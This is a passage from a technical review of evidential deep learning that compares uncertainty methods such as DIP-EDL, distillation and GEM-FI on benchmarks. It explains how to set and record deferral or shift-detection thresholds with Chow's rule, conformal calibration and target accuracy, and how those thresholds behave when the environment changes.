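They describe this as robustness, which is fair for detection, since the ranking doesn't change. But a fixed threshold is not robust. An alarm set at a vacuity of 0.1 would go off when the log density is 3.8 standard deviations below the training average with a multiplier of 0.1, but only at 8.4 standard deviations below with a multiplier of 10. The Brier scores don't show which multiplier is right, because they are better with a large one on familiar images and with a small one on unfamiliar images.

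#### Results on digits and photographs

Carlotti and colleagues compared DIP-EDL with seven other methods over four training runs each. The table shows AUROC for five of these eight methods. For the digit classifier, the unfamiliar inputs were Japanese characters.

| Method | Digits vs characters | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIP-EDL | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.966 | 95.0% |
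| Deep ensemble of five | 0.983 | 0.907 | 0.963 | 96.1% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.980 | 0.883 | 0.880 | 95.3% |
| Posterior Networks | 0.960 | 0.769 | 0.776 | 81.7% |
| Original evidential loss | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.752 | 75.4% |

DIP-EDL roughly matches an ensemble without needing five networks, which is its most impressive result. Its lead over the other evidential methods is less convincing because those baselines were weak. With the original loss, accuracy had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between runs, so training probably failed in some of them. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the same loss reached 90% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.962 on house numbers, and Posterior Networks reached an AUROC of 0.944. The two papers use different architectures, but DIP-EDL's advantage would be tiny against baselines that good.

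DIP-EDL did less well on telescope spectra. Carlotti and colleagues trained it to separate galaxies from quasars and used stars as the unfamiliar class. Its AUROC was 0.679, compared with 0.743 for the ensemble.

They also removed each of the three factors in turn. For the CIFAR-10 model and house numbers:

- Without the density, AUROC fell from 0.969 to 0.501.
- Without the classifier's probabilities, accuracy fell to 10% but AUROC stayed at 0.969.
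- Without n, AUROC stayed at 0.969 but the Brier score on familiar images rose from 0.098 to 0.765, because total evidence of about 1 can't outweigh a prior of 10.

All the detection therefore comes from the density estimate. A developer who only wants to detect distribution shift could set a threshold on the density directly and leave out the Dirichlet distribution.

#### Estimating density in high dimensions

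DIP-EDL needs an accurate density estimate, which is hard to get for inputs with many dimensions because small errors multiply. For a digit image with 784 pixels, 1% errors in the same direction at every pixel change the estimated density by a factor of about 2,600.

For digits, Carlotti and colleagues trained a normalizing flow (a neural network that learns a density) on the pixels. For CIFAR-10, they fitted one Gaussian distribution per class to the 640 features that the trained classifier computes from each image. Each Gaussian has about 205,000 separate variances and covariances, estimated from 4,000 images. Familiar and unfamiliar images can overlap in these features, as they did in the Posterior Network with two features.

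Random errors in the density estimate seem to be tolerable. When Carlotti and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the standardised log density, AUROC fell only from 0.963 to 0.951 on house numbers and from 0.901 to 0.873 on CIFAR-100. Systematic errors are more worrying, because a density model that consistently assigns high density to one kind of foreign image will never flag it. Natural Posterior Networks, which failed on house numbers, also relied on a density estimate.

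#### How Posterior Networks differ

Posterior Networks, which Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann introduced in 2020, also use density to count examples. Their formula is

evidence for class k = n × share of class k in the training set × density of x's features within class k

By Bayes' rule, this is the same product as in DIP-EDL if both methods use the same features and all estimates are exact. Carlotti and colleagues attribute Posterior Networks' weaker results partly to learned features, but DIP-EDL also uses learned features on CIFAR-10.

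The more important difference is that Posterior Networks learn the features and the densities together, while DIP-EDL fits the density after the classifier has finished training. Posterior Networks use an evidential loss whose optimum has a fixed total evidence, and the network can get close to that target by rescaling its features. In a six-dimensional feature space, for example, halving all distances multiplies the density by 64. The features can therefore compensate for n, and the evidence then no longer measures the number of observations. In DIP-EDL, no loss pulls the evidence towards a fixed target.

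DIP-EDL is a good detector, and its uncertainty also changes with the data as a posterior's should. But the scale of that uncertainty wouldn't carry over to another setting, because the evidence depends on an arbitrary multiplier and on the average density of the training set.

### Distilling many networks into one

Distillation gets the spread from actual disagreement between networks. The developer trains many ordinary classifiers that differ in some random way, collects their predictions for each training input, and then trains one evidential network to give those predictions a high probability density. Each new input then requires only one run of the evidential network.

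The disagreement among the networks determines the evidence, so nobody has to choose λ or ν. Suppose the networks' probabilities for class 1 average 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.12. A Dirichlet distribution with that mean and spread has parameters that sum to about 12, such as (9, 2, 1). If ten times as much data reduces the variance tenfold, the sum rises to about 129.

What the evidence means depends on what makes the networks differ. Shen and colleagues compared three versions:

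- Ensemble distillation, from Malinin and colleagues, uses networks with different random starting weights. Shen and colleagues trained 100.
- Self-distribution distillation, from Fathullah and Gales, uses one network with random dropout, which they ran 100 times per input.
- Bootstrap-Distill, their own method, uses the 100 networks trained on random 80% subsets.

#### Detection and selective classification

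The table shows AUROC for models trained on CIFAR-10, with mutual information as the score. Belief Matching was the best evidential method without distillation.

| Method | House numbers | Clothing | TinyImageNet | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap-Distill | 0.972 | 0.944 | 0.896 | 0.982 |
| Ensemble distillation | 0.958 | 0.927 | 0.890 | 0.957 |
| Self-distribution distillation | 0.891 | 0.879 | 0.839 | 0.903 |
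| Belief Matching | 0.975 | 0.936 | 0.874 | 0.988 |

Here Bootstrap-Distill is about as good as Belief Matching, which needs one training run instead of 101. Distillation has a stronger case on CIFAR-100, where Shen and colleagues report a clear advantage for Bootstrap-Distill and ensemble distillation. Ensemble distillation scored 0.781 on house numbers and 0.796 on clothing, higher than any of the six evidential methods without distillation. But self-distribution distillation scored only 0.316 on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, far below chance. Random dropout in a single network was apparently a poor source of disagreement for these images.

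In selective classification, a system keeps the predictions it is sure of and rejects the rest. Shen and colleagues measured how well each method ranked its mistakes as more uncertain than its correct answers. With entropy as the score, Bootstrap-Distill had an AUROC of 0.903 on CIFAR-10, against 0.904 for Fisher-EDL and 0.901 for Belief Matching. With the highest class probability as the score, its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 0.857, against 0.861 for Fisher-EDL.

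Fisher-EDL had a small lead on CIFAR-100, but its accuracy was 55.9%, compared with 65.4% for Bootstrap-Distill, so the lead doesn't make it the better choice. More importantly, neither score uses the spread of the Dirichlet distribution, which distillation is supposed to improve.

#### How close it comes to a posterior

Bootstrap-Distill's success in the sample-size test is better evidence for the spread, because it came from the networks agreeing more when they had more data. In DIP-EDL, a factor of n guarantees success.

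The size of the spread is still uncertain for two reasons. The first is that the 80% subsets overlap. In the example above, the fourfold error for a model that just predicts the average label would raise the sum of the parameters from 12 to 51. Using half of the data in each subset would remove the error for this simple model, but would make the networks less accurate. Checking whether half is also the right fraction for a neural network would require a comparison with networks trained on fresh data.

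The other reason is that the evidential network learns the spread on training inputs. Each training image belongs to about 80 of the 100 subsets, so most of the networks have already fitted its label and their predictions for it will tend to agree. Their predictions may differ much more on a new image of the same kind. Distillation needs only inputs and the networks' predictions for them, so a developer could use unlabelled images that none of the networks trained on. Adding some images from outside the training distribution would also help, since the evidential network otherwise never learns how much the predictions differ there.

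Bootstrap-Distill is the closest of these methods to a posterior. Its spread approximates how much predictions would vary between training sets, which is not Bayesian uncertainty but has a definite meaning. A standard deviation of 0.12 means the same amount of disagreement in any network trained this way, so the scale could in principle transfer between settings. For inputs unlike those used in distillation, however, the output is an extrapolation and may not match the disagreement at all.

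#### The cost of training 100 networks

Training takes about as much compute as training 101 ordinary networks, and the developer has to repeat it whenever the model changes. Shen and colleagues tried 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 subsets and found that detection improved with the number of networks, particularly on CIFAR-100. That much compute may be acceptable for a small image classifier, but it is infeasible for a large language model.

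A compromise that takes less computation would be to use a few resampled networks to set DIP-EDL's multiplier. The developer would measure the variance of the networks' predictions on held-out images and choose the multiplier that gives DIP-EDL the same average variance. Estimating one number should take far fewer than 100 networks. The multiplier would correct the average scale, but not errors in how the density estimate distributes evidence among inputs.

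### Converting a finished classifier

Many developers start from a large pretrained model that they can't afford to retrain even once. Chun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Transformation Network*, add a small network that turns such a model into an evidential one. The original model stays frozen, and the method has four steps:

1. The small network reads the last hidden layer of the original model and produces a distribution over scaling factors for the current input.
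2. The method draws several factors from this distribution and multiplies the model's raw class scores by each one.
3. A smooth function makes the rescaled scores positive, and adding a learned prior gives the Dirichlet parameters.
4. The final prediction is the average over the sampled factors.

Ordinary temperature scaling, a common way to improve calibration, uses the same factor for every input. Chun and colleagues want a separate factor for each input because standard training with the log loss doesn't control the overall size of the scores.

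They tested the method on image classification and on question answering with large language models. They measured how well confidence identifies correct predictions on familiar inputs and how well it separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. They report better results than other methods that work on already trained models, with no loss of accuracy and almost no extra running time. Both measurements use the area under the precision–recall curve, which, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores. So the results support using the method to rank inputs, but they don't test the amount of evidence.

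There are good reasons to doubt that the amount is a posterior quantity. The small network trains towards a fixed target strength, like a standard evidential network. It also learns from a small adaptation dataset and has no access to the pretrained model's training data, so it cannot count those examples.

The direction of the KL divergence also affects what low evidence means. Chun and colleagues start from the direction used in the earliest prior networks, which spreads out the Dirichlet distribution when an input can have several labels. For two classes and ν = 100, the Dirichlet parameters that minimize this loss sum to 101 if the label is certain, but only to about 0.42 if both labels are equally likely, regardless of the number of examples. Low evidence may therefore mean that a familiar input is ambiguous. This is useful for catching mistakes, but a detector for unfamiliar inputs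 would also flag ambiguous familiar ones.

The scale is unlikely to carry over between models, because the developer chooses ν and each converted model learns its own prior. With different priors, even the output that represents no evidence can differ, so a vacuity of 1 no longer has a fixed meaning.

### Adding gates and extra heads

Mohammed, Daneshfar and Liò (2026), in *GEM-FI*, keep the single evidential network but add several parts to it. They build on DAEDL, an earlier method that multiplies the raw class scores by a factor based on feature density. DAEDL fits the density model separately, and Mohammed and colleagues want the network to learn for itself which inputs have little support. GEM-FI has four main additions:

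- a density factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies the evidence
- a learned energy score and a gate that adjusts the class probabilities
- several evidential output layers, or heads, with learned weights for combining them
- a penalty that discourages the model from relying on heads whose predictions are very sensitive to small changes

On CIFAR-10, GEM-FI raised accuracy from DAEDL's 91.1% to 93.8% and cut the Brier score from 0.143 to 0.068. AUROC for detecting house numbers rose from 0.893 to 0.951. These gains are substantial, but GEM-FI also trained on synthetic outliers, which the other methods did not use, so some of the improvement in detection may come from the extra training examples rather than the new architecture. DAEDL's AUROC also varies between studies. Carlotti and colleagues measured 0.861 on the same pair of datasets.

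The gate isn't guaranteed to make predictions less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Mohammed and colleagues found that it usually becomes smaller for these inputs, but they point out that the network learns this behavior and the architecture doesn't enforce it. The gate also acts on the class probabilities, which the model then rescales to sum to one. Suppose the probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the gate is 0.2 for every class, rescaling cancels it and the prediction doesn't change. If the gate is 0.2 for the first class and 0.9 for the others, the prediction becomes 0.47, 0.26 and 0.26. The gate can therefore make a prediction less confident only by treating the classes differently, and it doesn't change the total evidence.

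The density factor reduces the total evidence, but it doesn't grow with the number of training examples. Doubling the training set leaves the density of the features roughly the same, and the formula has no term for the size of the training set. The factor also depends on the units of the feature space, because it rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1 around a density of 1. With many features, most log densities will be far from zero, so the factor will often be close to 0 or 1. Mohammed and colleagues describe it as a "hard" guardrail.

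GEM-FI is therefore best understood as a stronger detector that probably also predicts better on familiar inputs. Its evidence is no better justified as a posterior quantity than the original method's, and a threshold on it would apply only to the trained network it was set for.

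## Setting a threshold in one environment

A developer can calculate a threshold from costs if evidential uncertainty is a calibrated posterior, but must set it from held-out scores if the uncertainty is only a distribution-shift detector. A developer who has labelled mistakes can instead choose the threshold at which accepted predictions reach a target accuracy. All three methods assume that the system will keep receiving the same kind of input.

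### Calculating the threshold from costs

Suppose a wrong prediction costs 20 and a human review costs 1. If a calibrated network gives a prediction a probability q of being wrong, predicting costs 20q on average. Review is cheaper when 20q exceeds 1, so the system should defer when q exceeds 0.05. This is Chow's rule, from 1970. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general form, which is to defer when the expected cost of the best available prediction exceeds the cost of deferring.

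The review cost should include the cost of reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers are wrong 1% of the time, the review cost is 1.2 and the threshold rises to 0.06.

The theorem on epistemic calibration implies that the spread doesn't affect this decision. For example, the two-class outputs (29, 1) and (290, 10) both give an error probability of 0.033, so predicting has an expected loss of 0.67 either way. A system that deferred on (29, 1) because of its wider spread would have a loss of 1 instead.

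*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system only has to determine which side of the threshold a probability is on. This means the probabilities don't have to be accurate everywhere, and a developer can count the mistakes among held-out predictions with an error probability between 0.04 and 0.06. With 400 such predictions, the observed error rate has a standard error of about one percentage point, which is enough to tell 5% from 10% but not from 6%.

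Evidential networks can fail this check because the prior pulls their predictions towards equal probabilities. With ten classes and λ = 0.01, the best output assigns a probability of only 0.92 to a class that is certain to occur. The predicted error probability is then 0.08, so Chow's rule would send every input to a human. The rule can't accept any input until the target strength reaches 170, which means a λ of about 0.006 or less. Alternatively, the developer can use held-out labels to map each predicted error rate to the actual one, and apply the rule to the corrected values.

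The spread is useful for deciding where to gather data. Suppose the system often sees two kinds of input, with output (9, 1) for the first and (90, 10) for the second. The error probability is 0.10 for both, so it defers on both. If the posterior reading holds, there is a 37% chance that the true error rate is below 0.05 for the first kind, but only a 3% chance for the second. Labelling more inputs of the first kind could well show that they don't need review, while labelling more of the second would probably just confirm that they do. These calculations require a spread of the right size, which an ordinary evidential network can't provide if λ determines its total evidence.

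### Taking the threshold from ordinary inputs

If vacuity is only a detector score, no cost calculation can show whether 0.25 is high. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that use held-out data to obtain error guarantees for any trained model, provides a threshold without giving the score a meaning. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes the version for detecting outliers:

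1. Collect n ordinary inputs that the network did not train on.
2. Compute the score of each one and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply n + 1 by 1 − α, where α is the target false-alarm rate, and round up. The score at that position is the threshold.
4. Raise an alarm when a new input's score exceeds the threshold.

With 199 ordinary inputs for calibration and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 190th smallest score, because 200 × 0.95 = 190. A new ordinary input's score is equally likely to have any of the 200 ranks when added to the calibration scores. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the top ten, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%. A rate of 5% requires at least 19 calibration inputs, and a rate of 1% requires at least 99.

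The scale of the evidence has no effect on the alarms, because only the order of the scores matters. If a developer multiplied all of DIP-EDL's evidence by ten and recalibrated, the threshold would change, but the same inputs would raise alarms. For the same reason, calibration can't improve a poor ranking. *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (2026) makes this point about a conformal method for regression that widens every prediction interval by the same amount. The order of the widths doesn't change, so a system that abstains on the widest intervals abstains on the same inputs as before.

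Ties at the maximum vacuity can disable the alarm. A network with ReLU evidence can give some ordinary inputs no evidence, and therefore a vacuity of exactly 1. If ten or more of the 199 calibration inputs have this value, the threshold is 1 and no input's vacuity can exceed it.

#### The exchangeability assumption

The ranking argument requires the 199 calibration inputs and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 200 is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source satisfy this. Training images are unsuitable for calibration because the network has already learned to give them evidence, so their vacuities will tend to be too low and the resulting threshold will cause too many false alarms. Consecutive video frames are also unsuitable, because 199 frames from one drive may contain little more information than a single frame, and a new drive could differ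 from all of them.

The calibration set should also be free of foreign inputs. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) analyses why contamination usually makes the alarm fire too rarely. Suppose ten of the 199 inputs are foreign and have the ten highest scores. The threshold is then the lowest foreign score, which is higher than all 189 ordinary scores. The false-alarm rate falls to at most about 0.5%, but the system misses every foreign input that scores at or below the threshold.

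#### One calibration set can be unlucky

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes how much the rate varies between sets. With 199 inputs, the rate follows a Beta(10, 190) distribution, with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. About one developer in ten would, by chance, get a threshold with a long-run false-alarm rate above 7%. With 1,999 inputs, the standard deviation falls to 0.5 points.

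A developer who needs more assurance can use a stricter threshold. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes a method for choosing one that keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the target with a chosen probability. For 199 inputs, a 5% target and a probability of at least 90%, the method sets the threshold at the 194th smallest score instead of the 190th. The average false-alarm rate is then 3%, but the detector misses more shifts.

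The false-alarm rate can also differ between groups, for instance because some classes get less evidence than others. If one class makes up a tenth of the inputs, an overall rate of 5% could mean false alarms on half of that class and none elsewhere. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction* recommends a separate threshold for each group, calculated from that group's calibration scores. The true class of a new input is unknown, but the system can group inputs by predicted class.

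#### False alarms and missed shifts

The guarantee doesn't cover how many shifts the system will detect. A score that ignored the input and returned a random number would also have a false-alarm rate of 5%, but it would flag only 5% of foreign inputs. The developer has to measure detection separately by applying the chosen threshold to examples of the expected shifts.

Most alarms may be false even if the detector is good. Suppose one input in 1,000 is foreign, and the detector flags 80% of foreign inputs and 5% of the rest. Among 100,000 inputs, it will flag about 80 foreign ones and raise about 5,000 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms will be real.

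When a system reviews inputs in batches, it can instead limit the share of false alarms among the flagged inputs. Bates and colleagues prove that the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this on average when applied to conformal p-values. An input's p-value is one plus the number of calibration scores at least as high as the input's score, divided by n + 1, where n is the number of calibration inputs. With 199 calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.005, so for a batch of 1,000 and a target of 10% false alarms, the procedure flags either nothing or at least 50 inputs. Catching a few foreign inputs in a large batch would require a much larger calibration set.

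A system can use the conformal alarm together with Chow's rule. It should run the alarm first, because the error probabilities may be wrong for unfamiliar inputs. It can then use Chow's rule to decide whether to defer on the inputs that pass.

### Choosing a target accuracy

Costs can be hard to state. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of deciding when an autopilot should disengage. If labelled examples include some of the network's mistakes, the developer can set a target accuracy instead. The system accepts predictions that score below a threshold, and the developer chooses the threshold that accepts the most predictions while meeting the target.

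Franc and colleagues prove that the best rule accepts the inputs with the lowest error probabilities, even when the developer fixes the share of inputs to accept. So a score only has to rank inputs in order of error probability.

With labelled examples, you can also use costs to choose a threshold for a score that isn't a probability. On 1,000 examples with the same costs as before, a threshold that accepts 800 predictions with 20 mistakes costs 400 for mistakes plus 200 for reviews, or 600 in total. A stricter threshold that accepts 700 with 8 mistakes costs 460, and one that accepts 600 with 5 mistakes costs 500. The threshold that accepts 700 is therefore the best of the three.

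In *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026) set an accuracy target of 90% on DermaMNIST, a set of skin images in seven classes. They used the total variance of the Dirichlet distribution as their score, chose each threshold on a calibration set, and applied it unchanged to 1,002 test images. Macro F1 measures classification quality with equal weight for every class.

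| Model | Accuracy, all images | Share accepted | Accuracy, accepted | Macro F1, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet fitted to 50 ordinary networks | 79.7% | 70% | 89.9% | 0.63 |
| Evidential, squared error | 75.2% | 56% | 91.4% | 0.52 |
| Evidential, log loss | 76.1% | 63% | 91.3% | 0.43 |

All three thresholds worked about as intended. The ensemble missed its target by 0.1 points, which is well within random error for 701 accepted images. But the evidential networks' low F1 scores suggest they classified some of the rarer diagnoses poorly. A network can do this and still meet an average accuracy target if most of the accepted images belong to common classes.

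#### Leaving a margin

A threshold that barely meets the target on the calibration set will miss it on new data about half the time. A developer who tests a single threshold can allow at most 12 mistakes among 400 accepted predictions (an observed rate of 3%) to be 95% confident that the error rate of accepted predictions is below 5%. *Learn then Test* (2021) uses this kind of exact binomial bound and counts only the accepted examples.

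Trying many thresholds on the same examples weakens the guarantee, because one may pass by luck. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) found that a version without a correction for this violated its guarantee at a rate about equal to the stated failure probability, or somewhat above it. The problem seems mild in practice, and the developer can avoid it by choosing the threshold on one labelled set and checking it on another.

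Geifman and El-Yaniv correct for it by dividing the allowed failure probability among the thresholds they try. They used about 5,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and a network with 93.5% accuracy. For a target error of 1%, the system accepted 78.6% of new test images and was wrong on 0.92% of them. For a target of 5%, it accepted 96.0% and was wrong on 4.86%.

They report a guarantee with 99.9% confidence, but their bounds look too tight. At the 1% target, the system made about 31 mistakes on roughly 3,900 accepted calibration images. They report an upper bound of 0.99% on the error rate, but their formula gives about 1.3%, even without the correction for multiple thresholds. The test results are still encouraging, but a developer should recompute the bound before relying on it.

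A stricter threshold can also raise the error rate. If 100 accepted predictions include five mistakes and the stricter threshold removes 20 correct ones, the error rate rises from 5% to 6.25%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) handles this by calculating how much the chosen threshold could change if the calibration set were slightly different, and derives an accuracy bound from that.

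The threshold also applies only to the procedure that produced the scores. *Look Again Before You Abstain* studies systems that examine an image again instead of abstaining. The second look changes the scores, so the old threshold loses its guarantee. Recalibrating on the final scores restores the guarantee, and the system still accepts more claims than it would without the second look.

Even retraining with a different random seed can change how many predictions are accepted at a given error rate. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki trained 50 ordinary classifiers on a medical dataset and allowed each a 10% error rate on accepted predictions. The share of predictions accepted ranged from 56% to 69%.

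### Entropy and vacuity at the same accuracy

A May 2026 study shows how much the usefulness of vacuity can depend on training. In *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026) trained nine kinds of classifier to recognise 30 spoken words. Some used the standard evidential losses and others used a plug-in loss, which scores only the mean prediction. Hayta and colleagues prove that the difference between the two losses shrinks as evidence grows, and in their experiments the plug-in versions performed about as well as the standard ones.

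They then ranked test recordings by entropy or vacuity and accepted as many as possible while meeting a target accuracy. The table shows the share of all recordings that the system both accepted and classified correctly at a target of 99.9%, averaged over five training runs. The regularizer, taken from the original evidential method, penalizes evidence for wrong classes.

| Classifier | Regularizer | Entropy | Vacuity |
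|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | no | 88.4% | 62.0% |
| Softmax | yes | 84.5% | 80.4% |
| Evidential log loss | no | 75.6% | 47.1% |
| Evidential log loss | yes | 81.6% | 81.6% |

The regularizer changed the vacuity results by 18 and 34 percentage points, but the entropy results by only 4 and 6. An ordinary softmax classifier with entropy as the score gave the best result. At a target of 99%, the choice of score mattered much less for that classifier, which reached 96.5% with entropy and 95.5% with vacuity.

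The two evidential results with the regularizer are probably equal because the scores rank the recordings almost identically. If a network gives no evidence to the wrong classes, its output depends only on the evidence for the predicted class. With 30 classes, the error probability is then exactly 29/30 of the vacuity, and entropy also rises with vacuity. In that case vacuity is a good score for finding mistakes, but it carries the same information as the predicted probability, so a developer gains nothing by using it instead.

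Two problems make the effect of the regularizer less certain. Hayta and colleagues used weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, only in the models without the regularizer, so weight decay could explain part of the difference. Their two plug-in evidential models also don't fit the pattern, because vacuity did as well as entropy for them even though the paper lists both without the regularizer. Either vacuity can work without the regularizer or the list is wrong.

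Hayta and colleagues also chose the thresholds on the same test recordings that they used to measure accuracy. The results compare the rankings, but don't show that a threshold would keep its 99.9% accuracy on new recordings. Maintaining that accuracy after one extra mistake takes about 1,000 more accepted recordings, so a few difficult words can change the result considerably. The study covers only familiar inputs from one speech dataset, so vacuity could still be the better score for detecting shifts.

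### What to record with a threshold

A threshold is almost meaningless without the settings it was chosen for. In the two-class toy experiment by Carlotti and colleagues, a vacuity threshold of 0.1 would flag nearly every training point with ν = 10 and almost none with ν = 50.

The developer should store the following details with the threshold. The examples are for a ten-class detector.

| Detail | Example | Why it matters |
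|---|---|---|
| Score | vacuity, K/S | The same number means something else for entropy or mutual information |
| λ | 0.01 | Lowering it to 0.001 moves the vacuity target for familiar inputs from 0.091 to 0.0099 |
| Prior | one per class | With evidence of 90, vacuity is 0.10, but a total prior weight of 2 would make it 0.02 |
| Class set | the ten class names | Adding a class changes K and requires a new output layer |
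| Checkpoint | the exact file of trained weights | Another training run can rank the same inputs differently |
| Calibration data | 199 images, with their source, dates and selection rule | The guarantee covers only inputs exchangeable with these |
| False-alarm rate | 5% on average, from the 190th smallest score | The operator can compare it with the actual number of alarms |

For a threshold based on accuracy, the last row should give the target, the number of accepted calibration examples and the number of mistakes among them. For Chow's rule, it should give the two costs and the result of the calibration check near the threshold.

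## Moving a threshold to another environment

Suppose a developer sets a threshold on ordinary inputs from environment A, then uses the same network and threshold in environment B. If the uncertainty is only a detector score, an alarm in B means the input is unusual for A. It doesn't mean the network will be wrong, because B can look different without being harder. A threshold on a true posterior can keep its meaning in B, but only for some kinds of change. In either case, a new number of classes, a new unit or a new λ can make the old threshold useless.

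### What an alarm means in B

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a classifier's uncertainty is about which known label to assign, while detecting a shift requires knowing whether the input comes from a different distribution. One of their examples is a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs, it also accepted more than 95% of the pairs from another dataset with the same three labels. The threshold failed completely as a shift detector, but the system may still have been working, because the model could have labelled many of the new pairs correctly.

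The opposite result, where a threshold flags almost everything, is just as hard to interpret. In *From Activity Recognition to Shift Detection*, Cotti, Cominelli and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise twelve activities, such as walking and clapping, from how a person's body disturbs a Wi-Fi signal. All the training data came from one person, one room and one receiver position. They set a threshold on evidential uncertainty to flag 5% of familiar samples, then applied it to eleven datasets from changed conditions. The threshold flagged 5.2% of new samples from the original setting and an average of 82.5% of the shifted samples.

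The AUROC for each dataset shows how uneven the response was.

| Other change | Original receiver position | Position b | Position c |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.970 | 0.978 |
| Different person | 0.693 | 0.970 | 0.974 |
| Same person, a few hours later | 0.790 | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Office instead of laboratory, another day | 0.905 | 0.672 | 0.972 |

Moving the receiver alone made most samples look out-of-distribution, while a different person at the original position was much harder to detect. At position b, also changing the room and the day lowered the AUROC from 0.970 to 0.672. So the uncertainty doesn't measure how much the environment has changed in any ordinary sense.

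Cotti and colleagues do not report recognition accuracy after a shift, which they leave to future work, so the 82.5% could be mostly useful warnings or mostly false alarms. Their score also flags samples whose uncertainty is unusually low for the predicted activity, because a shift can make a network overconfident. An upper limit on vacuity alone would miss those samples.

*Uncertainty-inspired open set learning for retinal anomaly identification* does report accuracy, using F1, a measure of classification quality, averaged over the classes. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained an evidential network on eye photographs covering nine retinal conditions and applied one threshold to three test sets with the same nine classes.

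| Test set | Images | Flagged | F1, all images | F1, accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 2,010 | 9.75% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| Different source | 435 | 23.2% | 87.2% | 97.0% |
| Unfamiliar features, such as early disease | 3,716 | 47.6% | 77.2% | 91.9% |

The alarms helped, since F1 rose in every set when the system left the flagged images to a doctor. But at the same threshold, F1 among accepted images fell from less than 0.5 points below perfect to about 8 points below.

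Many of the extra alarms were probably unnecessary too. If we use F1 as a rough proxy for accuracy, the network would have classified about six in ten of the flagged images in the last set correctly. That set also contains ambiguous cases, so the high uncertainty may partly reflect difficulty instead of novelty.

Conformal calibration in A doesn't prevent this, because its guarantee covers only inputs exchangeable with the calibration data. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that thresholds from the original environment performed worse as the shift grew. In *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, one method's sets of possible grades were meant to contain the correct grade 90% of the time. They did on the original dataset, but only 65.7% of the time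 on photographs from another dataset.

### When a true posterior carries over

A threshold transfers best when only the frequency of each kind of input changes and the relation between input and outcome stays the same. Suppose a correct posterior gives clear images an error probability of 0.02 and blurred ones 0.20, and the system defers when that probability exceeds 0.05. If 10% of images are blurred in environment A and 50% in environment B, the share of deferred images rises from 10% to 50%. The threshold is still right for every image, because the chance of misreading a blurred image doesn't depend on how many others are blurred. Raising the threshold to get back to 10% deferrals would make the system worse, because most blurred images would then pass with a 20% error rate.

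This requires the probabilities to be right for each input, but a calibration test in A only checks them on average. In A, half of the earlier group of inputs with output (30, 10) have a true class 1 probability of 0.55 and half have 0.95, so the prediction of 0.75 matches the average. If 80% of the group in B have a probability of 0.55, the average there is 0.63 and the network is no longer calibrated, even though no input's true probability has changed.

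Ordinary classifiers can become much less well calibrated in a new environment. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports that a digit classifier had an expected calibration error of about 1.5% on images like those it was trained on, and 16.2% on another digit dataset. An evidential network won't necessarily do better just because its formulas look Bayesian.

If the relation between input and outcome changes, even a perfect posterior from A is wrong in B. For example, a second hospital might use a stricter definition of a disease, so the same images get different labels. Suppose the posterior for one kind of image is (950, 50), which puts the probability of the first class at 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.007. Under the new definition the true probability is 0.80. The posterior stays just as narrow because the images look the same, so no uncertainty threshold can detect the change.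 Adding 100 labels from B to the old counts, 80 of them in the first class, would change the posterior to (1030, 70) and lower the probability only to 0.94.

The probabilities also change if the disease is more or less common in the new environment. Suppose 10% of patients in A have the disease and a photograph indicates a 50% chance of it. If only 1% of patients in B have it, and the disease looks the same in both places, the same photograph indicates a chance of about 8%. This case is easier to repair, because a developer who knows both rates can correct the probabilities without retraining.

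A posterior might also give no warning about B. Li and colleagues point out that epistemic uncertainty about a model's weights vanishes as training data accumulate, even though inputs from outside the training distribution still exist. They trained a Bayesian last layer to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and it got worse at detecting images of anything else as they added training data.

This is a good objection to using a posterior over weights as a shift detector, but it is weaker against a posterior that counts nearby examples. In the DIP-EDL calculation, doubling the training set hardly changed the vacuity in an empty region, because the new examples fell elsewhere. Whether a posterior detects the shift to B therefore depends on how much weight its model gives to distant examples.

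### Adding or removing a class

An extra class can raise vacuity even when the evidence stays the same. With total evidence of 20, vacuity is 4/24 (0.167) for four classes and 5/25 (0.2) for five. A threshold of 0.18 would therefore accept the input with four classes and raise an alarm with five.

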